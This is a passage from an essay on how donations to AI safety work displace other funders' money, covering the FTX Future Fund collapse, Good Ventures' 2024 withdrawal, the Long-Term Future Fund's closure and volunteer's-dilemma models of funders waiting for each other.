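The smaller lottery charities are similar in size to many AI safety groups, but their funders are probably less similar. A village advice centre doesn't usually have several foundations looking for exactly its kind of project, while a promising interpretability team may send the same proposal to three foundations. The lottery results could therefore understate displacement in AI safety.

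Andreoni and colleagues cite a 2012 Canadian study in which charities that received government grants got less from foundations. A grant can attract individual donors who take it as evidence that a charity is good, but foundations may already know that. The same could be true of AI safety funders with technical staff, who can judge a team's competence without relying on another funder's grant.

### Public grants for university research

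University research is closer in subject to AI safety, and the studies of it that Andreoni and colleagues cite suggest crowding in. Connolly found in 1997 that academic research with more outside funding also tended to get more from the university itself. This is only a correlation, and a strong department would attract both kinds of money anyway. Payne reported in 2001 that increasing government grants to a university raised private donations to it.

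These findings are better evidence about donations to a university group, where the university might add a post or a laboratory, than about donations to an independent nonprofit. A large federal grant may make a university's alumni prouder to give, but a ten-person alignment lab has no alumni, and its other donors are mostly specialists.

### Who replaced the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has suddenly lost a major funder at least once. The Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022, according to Future Fund (2022). These covered all its causes, including pandemic prevention, so the amount for AI safety was smaller. FTX collapsed that November. Some grantees never received money they had been promised, and others wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return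 it to FTX's creditors.

The Future Fund's collapse is the reverse of the running example, because A disappears. The share of the lost money that other funders replaced would be a rough estimate of how much other funding the Future Fund's grants had been displacing.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was the obvious candidate to replace FTX's funding. It paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and community building, but said it would consider FTX grantees in its focus areas alongside other opportunities. It soon invited them to apply in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. There, it promised to consider the benefits of continuity, but warned that its bar would be higher than before and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

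The amount these grantees received is unclear. Five months later, a reader asked how many grants the programme had made and for how much, but nobody replied in the thread. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans for 2023* lists the programme among the year's grants but gives no amount.

In January 2023, Open Philanthropy published an estimate of the share of its recent grants that would meet its new funding bar. This is not a replacement rate, although it resembles one. To set the bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made over the previous 18 months to protect the long-term future, along with some from FTX-linked funders. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, reported that 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants by value would clearly qualify. The figure rose to 70% if he included grants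 that would qualify only under certain conditions, and he suggested 55% as a reasonable estimate.

That percentage excludes the FTX grants. It would be a fair guess at how much Open Philanthropy was willing to replace only if Open Philanthropy would have rated the Future Fund's grants about as highly as its own. That's doubtful, since the Future Fund set out to make "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". The percentage also doesn't show how many FTX grantees applied, or whether other funders had already helped them.

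Other funders evidently did not replace all of the Future Fund's money. In 2024 Coefficient Giving wrote that FTX's collapse had left "a sizable funding gap" in areas including AI risk. So the Future Fund had probably been paying for at least some work that nobody else would have funded soon, if at all.

Even a full list of replacement grants would be hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, so it had less money to replace FTX grants than in a normal year, and the episode could make displacement look lower than it usually is. But Open Philanthropy might also have rescued an established group to avoid a disruptive closure, even if it would never have funded the group from the start. Counting that rescue as displacement would overstate how much of Open Philanthropy's money the original FTX grant had freed.

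Total spending doesn't show how much displacement has occurred either. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's spending on the long-term future to stay flat or rise despite the higher bar, because so many more good projects lacked funding. Open Philanthropy (2025) later reported that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $40 million in 2024 to a projected total of more than $130 million in 2025. In a field growing this quickly, a rise in one funder's giving could mean that it is replacing another funder or that it would have expanded anyway.

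### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Good Ventures stopped funding some areas in 2024. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction around that time, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders had planned.

This withdrawal could be better evidence than the FTX collapse in one way. Good Ventures chose to leave, and the other funders didn't lose half their assets in the same year, so their reactions would be closer to normal. But the areas it left were not a random sample. If other funders avoided them for the same reasons, low replacement there would be weak evidence of whether funders would replace money lost by a mainstream interpretability group. A replacement rate also can't be calculated from this episode without figures for who took over which grants.

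None of these accounts gives a measured displacement rate for AI safety, though one may exist elsewhere. The American estimate of about 75% and the lottery estimate of roughly zero are too far apart, and their settings too different, for a donor to use the average.

A study like the one on lottery grants would be more useful. Funders have records of the applications they narrowly rejected, and could check how many of those projects found money elsewhere, how much they got and how long it took. The sample would be smaller than the lottery's, but the Alignment Project alone has turned down hundreds of applications.

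## A funder of last resort and what a small donor's money then buys

Suppose B is now much richer than A and acts as a funder of last resort, paying for every project above its bar that other donors leave unfunded. Its marginal grant is still worth 4 units per $100,000, so its bar is 4. A gives $1,000 to the project worth 10 units. B pays the remaining $99,000 and puts the $1,000 it saved into its marginal grant. A's $1,000 adds 0.04 units, the same as if A had given it to B's marginal grant directly.

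The result would be the same if A had picked a project worth 20 units, or 5. A's choice among the projects B is willing to fund makes no difference, so a donor with no time for research can copy B's list and do as much good per dollar as B's marginal grant. A's choice does matter below the bar, because B won't fund those projects. If A gives $100,000 to a project worth 3 units, the donation buys 3 units.

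### When the large funder doesn't fill the gap

The model assumes that B knows of the project, is willing and able to pay for it, notices A's gift, and spends what it saves. The table shows what happens to a gift to the 10-unit project when one of these conditions fails.

| What fails | What A's money pays for | Units per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B's marginal grant | 4 |
| B doesn't know of the project | The project | 10 |
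| B won't fund this kind of work | The project | 10 |
| B lacks the staff or the legal freedom to pay | The project | 10 |
| B doesn't notice the gift | Extra spending at a grantee B has already funded | About 4 or less |
| B never spends half of what it saves | Half as much of B's marginal grant | 2 |

If B doesn't notice the gift, the grantee receives B's full grant as well as A's money. B has already paid for everything there worth more than 4, so A's money can't buy anything worth much more than that. It might buy computing time worth nearly 4, or a hire the grantee had decided wasn't worthwhile. The grantee might also save the money until next year, when B sees the surplus and cuts its grant, so the displacement happens a year late.

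A donor who finds an unfunded project often can't tell whether B missed it or looked at it and judged it below the bar. Suppose ten unfunded projects all look good to A. B missed two that are worth 10 units each and rejected eight that are worth 2 each. A project picked at random from the ten is worth 3.6 units on average, less than the 4 A could get by copying B. A can improve its odds by asking whether B considered the project and, if so, why B rejected it.

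### Coefficient Giving's claim of 2 to 5 times

Coefficient Giving is only roughly a funder of last resort for AI safety. It knows most of the established groups and has the money to support them, but it has never claimed to fund every worthwhile project. In October 2025 it claimed that outside donors can typically do 2 to 5 times as well as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, which depends on Coefficient Giving leaving some good projects unfunded. In the running example, where B's marginal grant is worth 4 units, such projects would be worth 8 to 20 units to the donor.

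Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for the claim:

- Good Ventures turns down some outstanding projects.
- Many grantees, especially in policy, need a wider range of funders.
- With so much of the money in one place, other donors can correct the large funder's blind spots and make different bets.
- The whole field is underfunded. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy for climate change in 2023 was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024.

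The first reason directly supports the claim because a donor who pays for a project that Good Ventures has turned down gets the project's full value.

The second can support it too. At grantees that limit how much of their budget comes from Good Ventures, $1 from someone else can lead Good Ventures to give about $1 more. With r = 1 in the earlier formula, a donor's dollar is worth 2v − w. That is twice the value of Good Ventures' marginal funding if the project is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and five times if it is 3 times as good. If the project is no better than the marginal grant, the extra dollar from Good Ventures adds nothing.

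The other two reasons support this claim less strongly. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations can't do much to correct its blind spots. If the field is underfunded, Good Ventures' marginal grants are also worth more, so underfunding doesn't explain why an outside gift would be several times better.

The figure is an adviser's own estimate of what its advice is worth, and outsiders can't check it. Coefficient Giving also aimed the offer at donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone with $1,000 to give doesn't get a custom list of recommendations, and their donation may do no more good than Good Ventures' marginal grant.

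### Projects Good Ventures won't fund

According to *An update from Good Ventures*, the areas Good Ventures dropped in 2024 made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and it also stopped expanding into new causes by default. For example, it declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy expected these changes to make other funders' marginal opportunities look stronger.

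Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments, saying that every area he funded took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he preferred to "leave potential value on the table" where he lacked conviction. A refusal for these reasons is only weak evidence that a project is bad, so donors have less reason to worry about funding projects that B has rejected.

Donors had trouble finding out what Good Ventures had excluded. Commenters asked for a list and pieced together a partial one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, argued that the policy was closer to a blacklist of certain communities and ideas than a list of causes. Lightcone worked on AI safety but apparently could no longer get Good Ventures' money. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and had needed to draw the lines broadly.

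On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had relaxed its exclusions. Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. A donor who funded digital minds research in early 2025 probably displaced none of Good Ventures' money, though the same gift a year later might have displaced some.

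### Giving where the large funder gives too little

Ariel Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* takes this reasoning further with an investment example. Alice is one of ten portfolio managers, who each invest $1 million and share the total return equally. She wants the combined $10 million to be 70% in stocks and 30% in bonds, but the other nine are putting everything into stocks. Alice should put her whole $1 million into bonds, although she prefers stocks, because that brings the combined portfolio as close to her ideal as she can get it.

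In the same way, a donor who wants most AI safety money to go to technical research might still give only to policy work, if the largest funders give policy less than that donor thinks it should get.

One commenter found Simnegar's advice uncooperative. Suppose 100 managers have equal amounts to invest. Fifty want only stocks, and fifty want an even split between stocks and bonds. If they all invest according to their own preferences, the total is 75% stocks and 25% bonds. If the second group follows Simnegar's advice, it puts everything into bonds, and the total is 50% of each. That group gets the mix it wanted, and the other group's views have no effect.

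The approach also gives managers a reason to hide or misstate their allocations, because doing so stops the others from offsetting them. The commenter worried that large funders might respond by keeping their grants secret, and that donors might lie in surveys about where they give.

Simnegar agreed that these would be terrible norms, but replied that they follow from applying game theory to donations in general, including ordinary attempts to avoid displacement. A donor who ignores what other donors do, while those donors adjust to the first donor's choices, can end up with less influence than seems fair.

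The objection is strongest when funders disagree about what deserves money. If Coefficient Giving gives little to a research agenda because its staff think the agenda is poor, a donor who fills the gap partly undoes a considered judgement. The same commenter acknowledged that the objection is much weaker for the areas Good Ventures excluded. Good Ventures left them to limit what it had to engage with, and Moskovitz had said he wanted other people to fund them.

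Simnegar's argument also treats all donors' money as interchangeable. Another commenter pointed out that a large funder can consult experts and promise years of support, so it may have better opportunities in a neglected area than a small donor. And an area can look neglected just because the donor has counted too few funders. For example, work to protect democracy might receive almost nothing from funders focused on AI risk but a great deal from other funders.

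### Money that may never be spent

Tristan Cook's *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* (2023) examines the case in the last row of the table, where B never spends some of what it saves. Cook assumes that a large funder fully funds the programmes above its bar and that money has no use after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A donor's gift to one of those programmes leaves the large funder with more money, but some of that money may still be unspent when AGI arrives.

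The funder spends a fixed fraction f of its initial capital each year, so after t years it has spent ft of it, up to a maximum of all of it. Cook assumes that the freed money would go to programmes as good as the one the donor chose. If AGI arrives after t years, the donor's gift keeps this share of its apparent value:

min(ft, 1)

If the funder spends 5% a year and AGI arrives in ten years, the gift keeps half its value. The donor should then prefer any programme below the large funder's bar that is more than half as good as those above it.

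Cook applied the model to Open Philanthropy's global health spending because its spending pace and funding bar were relatively clear. Open Philanthropy had said the best strategy was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets a year. Cook estimated that the actual rate had been about 2–5%, based on past grants and guesses about Moskovitz's wealth, and gave Open Philanthropy about a 20% chance of reaching its target. For the arrival of AGI, he used a distribution based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, with a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039.

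With these inputs, a gift to one of GiveWell's top charities kept about 55% of its apparent value. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030, it kept about 35%. GiveWell's marginal programmes were at the time about 7 to 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, so a gift that kept 55% of its value would be about 4 times as cost-effective as cash. Cook suggested that small donors look instead at programmes 5 to 7 times as cost-effective as cash, which the large funder would not pay for.

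Cook was confident that the effect was real but thought it was probably smaller than the model implied. After a commenter pointed out that the world might not change completely as soon as AGI arrives, Cook added a chance of a slower transition, during which the funder could still spend its remaining money usefully. This raised the results by only about 5 percentage points.

Both inputs have changed since 2023. In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away, compared with 16 years for Cook's median. The table shows the share of a gift's value that remains at different spending rates, ignoring slower transitions.

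| Spending per year | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 6 years | AGI in 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 18% | 48% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Good Ventures is also giving faster. Tuna has told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a spend-down rate, a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, up from just over $1 billion in 2025. But Good Ventures' assets have also grown, so the share it spends may not have doubled. If all the money came from Good Ventures, $2 billion would be 10% of a $20 billion fortune but 5% of a $40 billion one.

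A funder that spends faster gets more of its money out in time, but it usually has to accept weaker projects. If its bar is 8 times cash and it spends 30% of its money in time, a freed dollar is worth 2.4 times cash. If it lowers the bar to 6 and spends 60% in time, a freed dollar is worth 3.6 times cash.

Even a generous funder can take a while to spend the money it saves. GiveWell expects to grant close to or more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving has allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for that year, so unless GiveWell grants well over that, other donors' gifts may only add to the money it carries into 2027.

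The discount is probably smaller for AI safety than for global health, since a funder worried about AGI has a reason to spend its safety money before AGI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk and should be spending at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have since risen sharply, but its staff time is limited, and freed money doesn't add to it. If B spends only 60% of the freed money before AGI arrives, A's gift to the 10-unit project is worth 2.4 units rather than 4, and A would do better to fund a 3-unit project that B had rejected.

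### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026

Small funds can pay for projects that a large funder doesn't know about or finds too small to investigate. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did this for nine years. When it started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety. Anyone could apply at any time, and most of its managers chose grants part-time while working on research or running organisations.

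The fund paid out $12 million in 2022. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), written by two people who worked on the fund, lists some of its grants, including $200,000 for a new alignment group at the University of Cambridge, $23,544 for a podcast on AI risk, and $316,000 for an early round of the training programme MATS. MATS later became one of Coefficient Giving's main examples of its own successful grants. In such a case, a small fund's early grant can do a lot of good even if a large funder would pay for the programme later.

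Linch and calebp thought it fairly likely that any particular project on the list would otherwise have found money elsewhere in some form. But Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that the LTFF and its sister fund had often supported projects that her organisation thought valuable "but didn't encounter ourselves", so the model's first condition had failed for those projects.

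Donations to the LTFF could still displace money from Open Philanthropy, which provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave a fixed grant, and an extra $1 from the public could lead it to give $1 less. In 2023 it replaced the fixed grant with a temporary matching offer, partly to prevent this.

That year, the fund's managers thought they could make good use of $1 million a month but expected to have only about $360,000, even with the match. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who evaluated a batch of applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar and was not acting as a funder of last resort for all of these projects. It might have considered some of them too weak, but the managers believed their grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's in AI safety.

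The managers closed the LTFF in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* acknowledges that other grantmakers now run large programmes for technical research, policy, fieldbuilding and people changing careers. AI company employees may also donate billions of dollars. With more funders, an LTFF grant was more likely to displace another funder's money than in 2017.

But the manager who announced the closure didn't say the gaps had disappeared, and gave other reasons for stepping back. One was that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. The manager also argued that the field needs people who notice neglected ideas more than it needs extra hours of evaluation, and that full-time grantmaking isn't a good way to develop the judgement this takes.

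Another problem was that the fund was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so some of the grants its manager was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for the centre. These included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and groups close to policy advocacy. A large foundation may avoid the same grants for the same reasons, so a donor who can make them easily has an advantage.

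### Whether a reliable funder weakens fundraising

If B fills whatever gap remains, a grantee that raises $10,000 elsewhere gets $10,000 less from B, so it spends time on fundraising and ends up with no more money. The American charities that Andreoni and Payne studied cut their fundraising after receiving government grants, and a safety group that trusts B to cover its budget has an even stronger reason to do so.

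The LTFF's history fits this pattern. Open Philanthropy had been paying much of its costs, and its managers had made little effort to find donors. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, estimated that his team spent about 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money. When the fund made an urgent public appeal in August 2023, it raised about $1.1 million in roughly two weeks, including firm promises. Without the appeal, it had expected about $720,000 in six months. The match made giving more attractive, and some regular donors probably just gave earlier than usual, but the fund could evidently have raised more by asking.

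Large gifts don't always have this effect. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied $5 billion that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave to 567 nonprofits between 2020 and 2022. Within two years, recipients had received additional contributions worth 64% of the average gift, compared with similar nonprofits that Scott hadn't funded. Scott's gifts were unrestricted and didn't shrink when a nonprofit raised money elsewhere, so they created a different incentive from a funder that tops up the budget every year.

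Less fundraising isn't necessarily bad. If a researcher spends two weeks on applications that only move money between similar funders, the field loses two weeks of research. Fundraising is more valuable when it brings in money that donors would otherwise have spent on something much less useful, or when it protects a group against the loss of its main funder.

Good Ventures' 2024 exit showed that this risk was real. Open Philanthropy apologised to affected grantees for the surprise and called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems that could have brought in other funders. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the time the field had lost. He recalled that after the FTX Future Fund arrived, the field seemed likely to have several large funders soon, and that he returned to the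 problem only after FTX collapsed.

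## Why funders hold back and wait for others to pay

A project that several funders would support can still go without money because each hopes that another will pay. GiveWell's 2014 blog post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she has a reason to keep her money for something else, and the same is true for Bob if he learns of her plans. Each therefore gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to decide.

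GiveWell thought that Alice and Bob should be honest with each other and each pay half. Michelle Hutchinson replied in the comments that this is best only if each trusts their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise, they wouldn't mind who paid for the charity and could choose the next-best one together. In the running example, A and B have the same next-best project, so they only need to agree on who funds which. They would have more reason to hide their plans if their next-best projects differed.

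### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies a game in which a whole group benefits if one member pays a cost. To turn the running example into this game, suppose A and B both value the first project at 10 units, but each has a different next-best project, which it values at 4 and the other values at 0. They decide at the same time without talking. A funder that waits spends its $100,000 on its own next-best project. If both fund the first project, the second $100,000 does no good.

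| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 10, B gets 14 |
| A waits | A gets 14, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each funder does best to wait if the other will pay, and to pay if the other will wait. The game therefore has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither funder gains by changing only its own choice) where one funder pays and the other waits. Each funder prefers the equilibrium where the other pays, and they can't settle on either without talking.

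In a third equilibrium, neither funder can predict the other. Let p be the chance that B pays. A gets 10 units if it pays. If it waits, it gets 4 units from its own project, plus 10 with probability p. A has no reason to prefer either choice when:

10 = 4 + 10p

This gives p = 0.6. The same reasoning applies to B, so each funder pays with probability 60%. In general, if the project is worth v and a funder gives up c by paying for it, each pays with probability 1 − c/v. Both wait with probability (c/v)², which is 16% here. Real funders don't decide at random, but the 60% can represent A's uncertainty about what B will do.

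There is also a 36% chance that both pay, so more than half the time the project gets either no money or twice what it needs. Each funder gets 10 units on average, the same as if it had paid. If they agreed that one would pay and the other wouldn't, they would average 12.

Diekmann considered whether players could avoid this problem through "superrationality", where they all reason alike and choose the rule that works best if everyone follows it. In this example, each funder would pay with 80% probability. The project would then go unfunded only 4% of the time, but each funder would expect just 10.4 units and could do better by waiting if the other followed the rule. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definitive answer only if the players can talk freely.

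### Why more funders can make failure likelier

Suppose n funders are all willing to pay for the project. A is still indifferent between paying and waiting only when there's a 40% chance that all the others will wait. With more funders, each must be more likely to wait to keep that chance at 40%. The project goes unfunded if A and all the others wait, so the chance of failure rises towards 40% as the number of funders grows.

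Diekmann (1993) gives the general formula. Each funder waits with probability (c/v)^(1/(n − 1)), so the project goes unfunded with probability (c/v)^(n/(n − 1)).

| Willing funders | Chance that each pays | Chance that nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |

In this model, funders hold back partly because they risk paying for something another funder has already covered. If all the funders who come forward split the bill, each is more willing to come forward. This lowers the chance of failure from 16% to about 6% with two funders, and from 32% to about 15% with five. The chance still rises with the number of funders, as Weesie and Franzen predicted for games in which volunteers share the cost. Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) found the same pattern when only one of the volunteers has to pay.

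As a possible exception, *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that larger groups may succeed more often if the total cost falls when several people volunteer and the cost of volunteering is low enough. Funders might save some money by sharing reviews and legal work, but the grant itself costs the same however many of them pay.

People in experiments do better than the theory predicts. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. They could explain this by adding some randomness to their model of people's choices. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), other experiments typically don't find that larger groups fail more often either.

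Some people also prefer to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one unlucky member. The others had 30 seconds to volunteer to give up $1, or $4 in some sessions, so that the unlucky member would get the rest of the $10. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. If each funder has a 20% chance of sharing this preference, the chance of finding at least one who does is 67% among five funders and 89% among ten.

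Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that another 15% to 38% were "last-resort" types, who would help if nobody else did but would prefer that someone else help. The large AI safety funders are probably closer to this type, so the experiments may understate the problem among them.

The model also leaves out that real funders can talk to each other and that they deal with each other every year, so a funder that always waits may get a reputation for it. A well-known safety group is therefore unlikely to go unfunded just because two funders misjudged each other. But talking helps only if funders tell the truth, and each might falsely claim to have no money left.

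Donors can also learn to wait through repeated experience. The economist S. Nageeb Ali thought that if Good Ventures filled whatever gaps other donors left, those donors might take a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). He said that people in experiments also gradually move towards the behaviour the theory predicts as they learn how a new rule affects them.

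### When funders can wait for months

In practice, funders don't all decide at the same moment. If they can see whether anyone has paid yet, they have to choose how long to wait, as Weesie (1994) points out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which delay hurts everyone but whoever gives in first pays for the work.

Suppose the 10-unit project loses half a unit of value for every month it goes without money, while the funders' next-best projects keep their value. A loses 0.5 units by waiting another month but saves 4 if B pays during that month, so waiting is worth it for A if B's chance of paying that month is above 12.5%.

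In the equilibrium where neither funder can predict the other, each has about a 12.5% chance of paying in any month. After six months, the project is worth only 7 units, and there is still roughly a one in five chance that neither funder has paid. With five funders, the chance that none has paid by then is nearly two in five. If the project lost value half as fast, the funders would be in less of a hurry and the wait would be about twice as long.

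Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that the wait can disappear if all the funders know what the others stand to gain and lose. Suppose A and B each want the other to fund a project that loses value with delay. A's next-best project is worth 4 units and B's is worth 8. After four months the delayed project is worth only 8, so B will no longer pay for it. A still would, knowing that B won't. B can work this out and wait for A. A can't gain by holding out, so it pays on the first day.

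In their model, other things being equal, the first person to pay is the one who has the most to gain relative to the cost, is most impatient, or will enjoy the benefit longest. In Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, each person knows only their own cost, and people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost pays, but only after a delay. Funders can cause the same kind of delay by hiding how good their next-best projects are.

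A deadline can shorten the wait, and Morath (2011) considers time limits an important influence on how efficient these games are. A funder can also make it cheaper for others to go first. On *Lightcone Commons*, if someone with a budget for quick grants gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next funding round goes back into their budget.

Much of the harm from a long wait falls on the grantee. A researcher without a salary may take another job after three months, and a policy group may miss the vote it wanted to influence. Each funder still has its $100,000 and can spend it on other projects.

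### Slow review and deliberate waiting

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for faster giving to AI safety, claims that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that funders are waiting for each other.

Two grant evaluators writing in 2026 blamed delays on slow review. Zvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described a strained Survival and Flourishing Fund process. The recommenders had more than 200 applications to consider, even after a first filter, and each was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. Zvi often spent far longer and still felt short of time.

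*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to understand, since he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use.

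lukeprog declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- Coefficient Giving funded it recently and can't investigate every grantee's new needs every few months.
- It is in the queue, and no one has time to look at it soon.

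Any of these could be true even if Coefficient Giving isn't waiting for another funder to pay. But a funder with a long queue has to leave some projects until last, and it loses least by leaving those that someone else is likely to fund. So a staff shortage can lead to strategic waiting even if nobody plans it.

From outside, a slow review looks the same as a funder waiting for someone else to pay. More staff would shorten the review but do little about the waiting. A grantee can ask what the funder still needs to know. If the answer is only what other funders have decided, more documents probably won't speed up the decision.

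Deliberate waiting is hard to document because a funder that does it has a reason to keep quiet, but some of GiveWell's donors have been open about it. In December 2014, GiveWell said it would generally stop sending its flexible money to a charity that had reached its funding target. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* says it expected some donors to respond by delaying their gifts or not reporting them, but thought the effect would be small. A reader, Maxwell Fritz, commented that the policy made him more likely to wait until the giving season was over.

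GiveWell tried to give donors less reason to wait. Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season instead of waiting to fill the gaps that other donors left. GiveWell also limited its updates on how much each charity had raised. When one large donor revealed a planned gift, GiveWell compromised on that charity's target.

### What waiting does to honesty

Suppose funder A asks a safety group whether funder B is likely to fund it. If the group says yes, A may hold back, so the group has a reason to play down B's interest. But if A is unsure about the project and B's support would reassure it, the group has a reason to exaggerate B's interest. A can't rely on either answer unless it trusts the group.

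*Lightcone Commons* says that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, and that funders often find it very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that grantees in that community have been unusually frank with grantmakers. Its author worries that people may become less honest as they compete for donations from Anthropic's staff.

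A funder of last resort can unintentionally discourage grantees from being frank about other income, because those who mention it get smaller grants. Grantees have less to fear if the funder says in advance how it will respond.

Funders also keep useful information from each other. lukeprog wrote that in some cases he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of its reasons for not funding a group applied to each applicant. Without that information, the fund can't tell whether Coefficient Giving has rejected a group or just hasn't looked at it yet.

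### When waiting makes sense

Waiting for another funder's review is reasonable if the review could change the decision. Suppose funder A can pay for only one of two projects. The first is equally likely to be worth 18 units or 2, and the second is worth 4. Funder B is about to find out what the first project is worth, but has no money left to fund it. If A funds the first project now, it gets 10 units on average. If A waits, it can fund the first project if it's worth 18 and the second otherwise, for an average of 11. If a good first project loses half a unit for each month of delay, A should wait up to four months.

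If the project were worth either 15 or 5, A would gain nothing by waiting, because it would prefer the project to the 4-unit alternative in both cases. And if every funder waits for another's review, they face the volunteer's dilemma again, this time over whose staff will spend time on the review.

A may also be right to leave a project to B if A has a much better use for its own money. Suppose the project is worth 10 units, A's next-best project is worth 9, and B's is worth 4, and both funders agree on these values. The total is 19 units if B pays for the first project, but only 14 if A does. Still, A can get the same result sooner by telling B about A's other project than by waiting in silence.

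Finally, some projects shouldn't grow too fast. lukeprog says that even Coefficient Giving can take on only so many early-career staff before it needs more experienced managers, and a small research group can have the same problem. If a second $100,000 would add only 2 units this year but 8 next year, once the first new researchers have settled in, B has good reason to wait. But it should tell the group now, so that the group can plan its hiring and doesn't spend the year looking for money that B already intends to give.

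## Filling the gap, splitting it, or cutting a grant after others give

A large funder can give smaller donors less reason to wait by telling them how it will respond to their gifts. Holden Karnofsky compared three responses in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), when GiveWell had to recommend how much its top charities should get from Good Ventures.

Good Ventures could wait until individuals had made their December donations and then fill any remaining gaps. It could match their donations dollar for dollar. Or it could use what Karnofsky called splitting, and pay a fixed share of the gap regardless of what other donors did.

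Suppose B is the large funder and the 10-unit project can use any amount up to $100,000. B's marginal grant is worth 4 units per $100,000, and if B splits the gap, it pays half.

| B's rule | What an outside $1 adds at the project | Value per $100,000 from outside | Does the gap close? | What outside donors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill what remains | $0 | 4 | Always | To wait, or give elsewhere |
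| Match | $2 | 16 | If outsiders give $50,000 | Their gifts count double |
| Split | $1 | 10 | If outsiders give $50,000 | Their gifts count in full |

If outside donors give only $20,000, the project ends up with $40,000 under matching and $70,000 under splitting. Matching also lets outside donors decide how much B gives to each project, and B may think they have chosen badly. Under splitting, B covers half of every gap it considers important.

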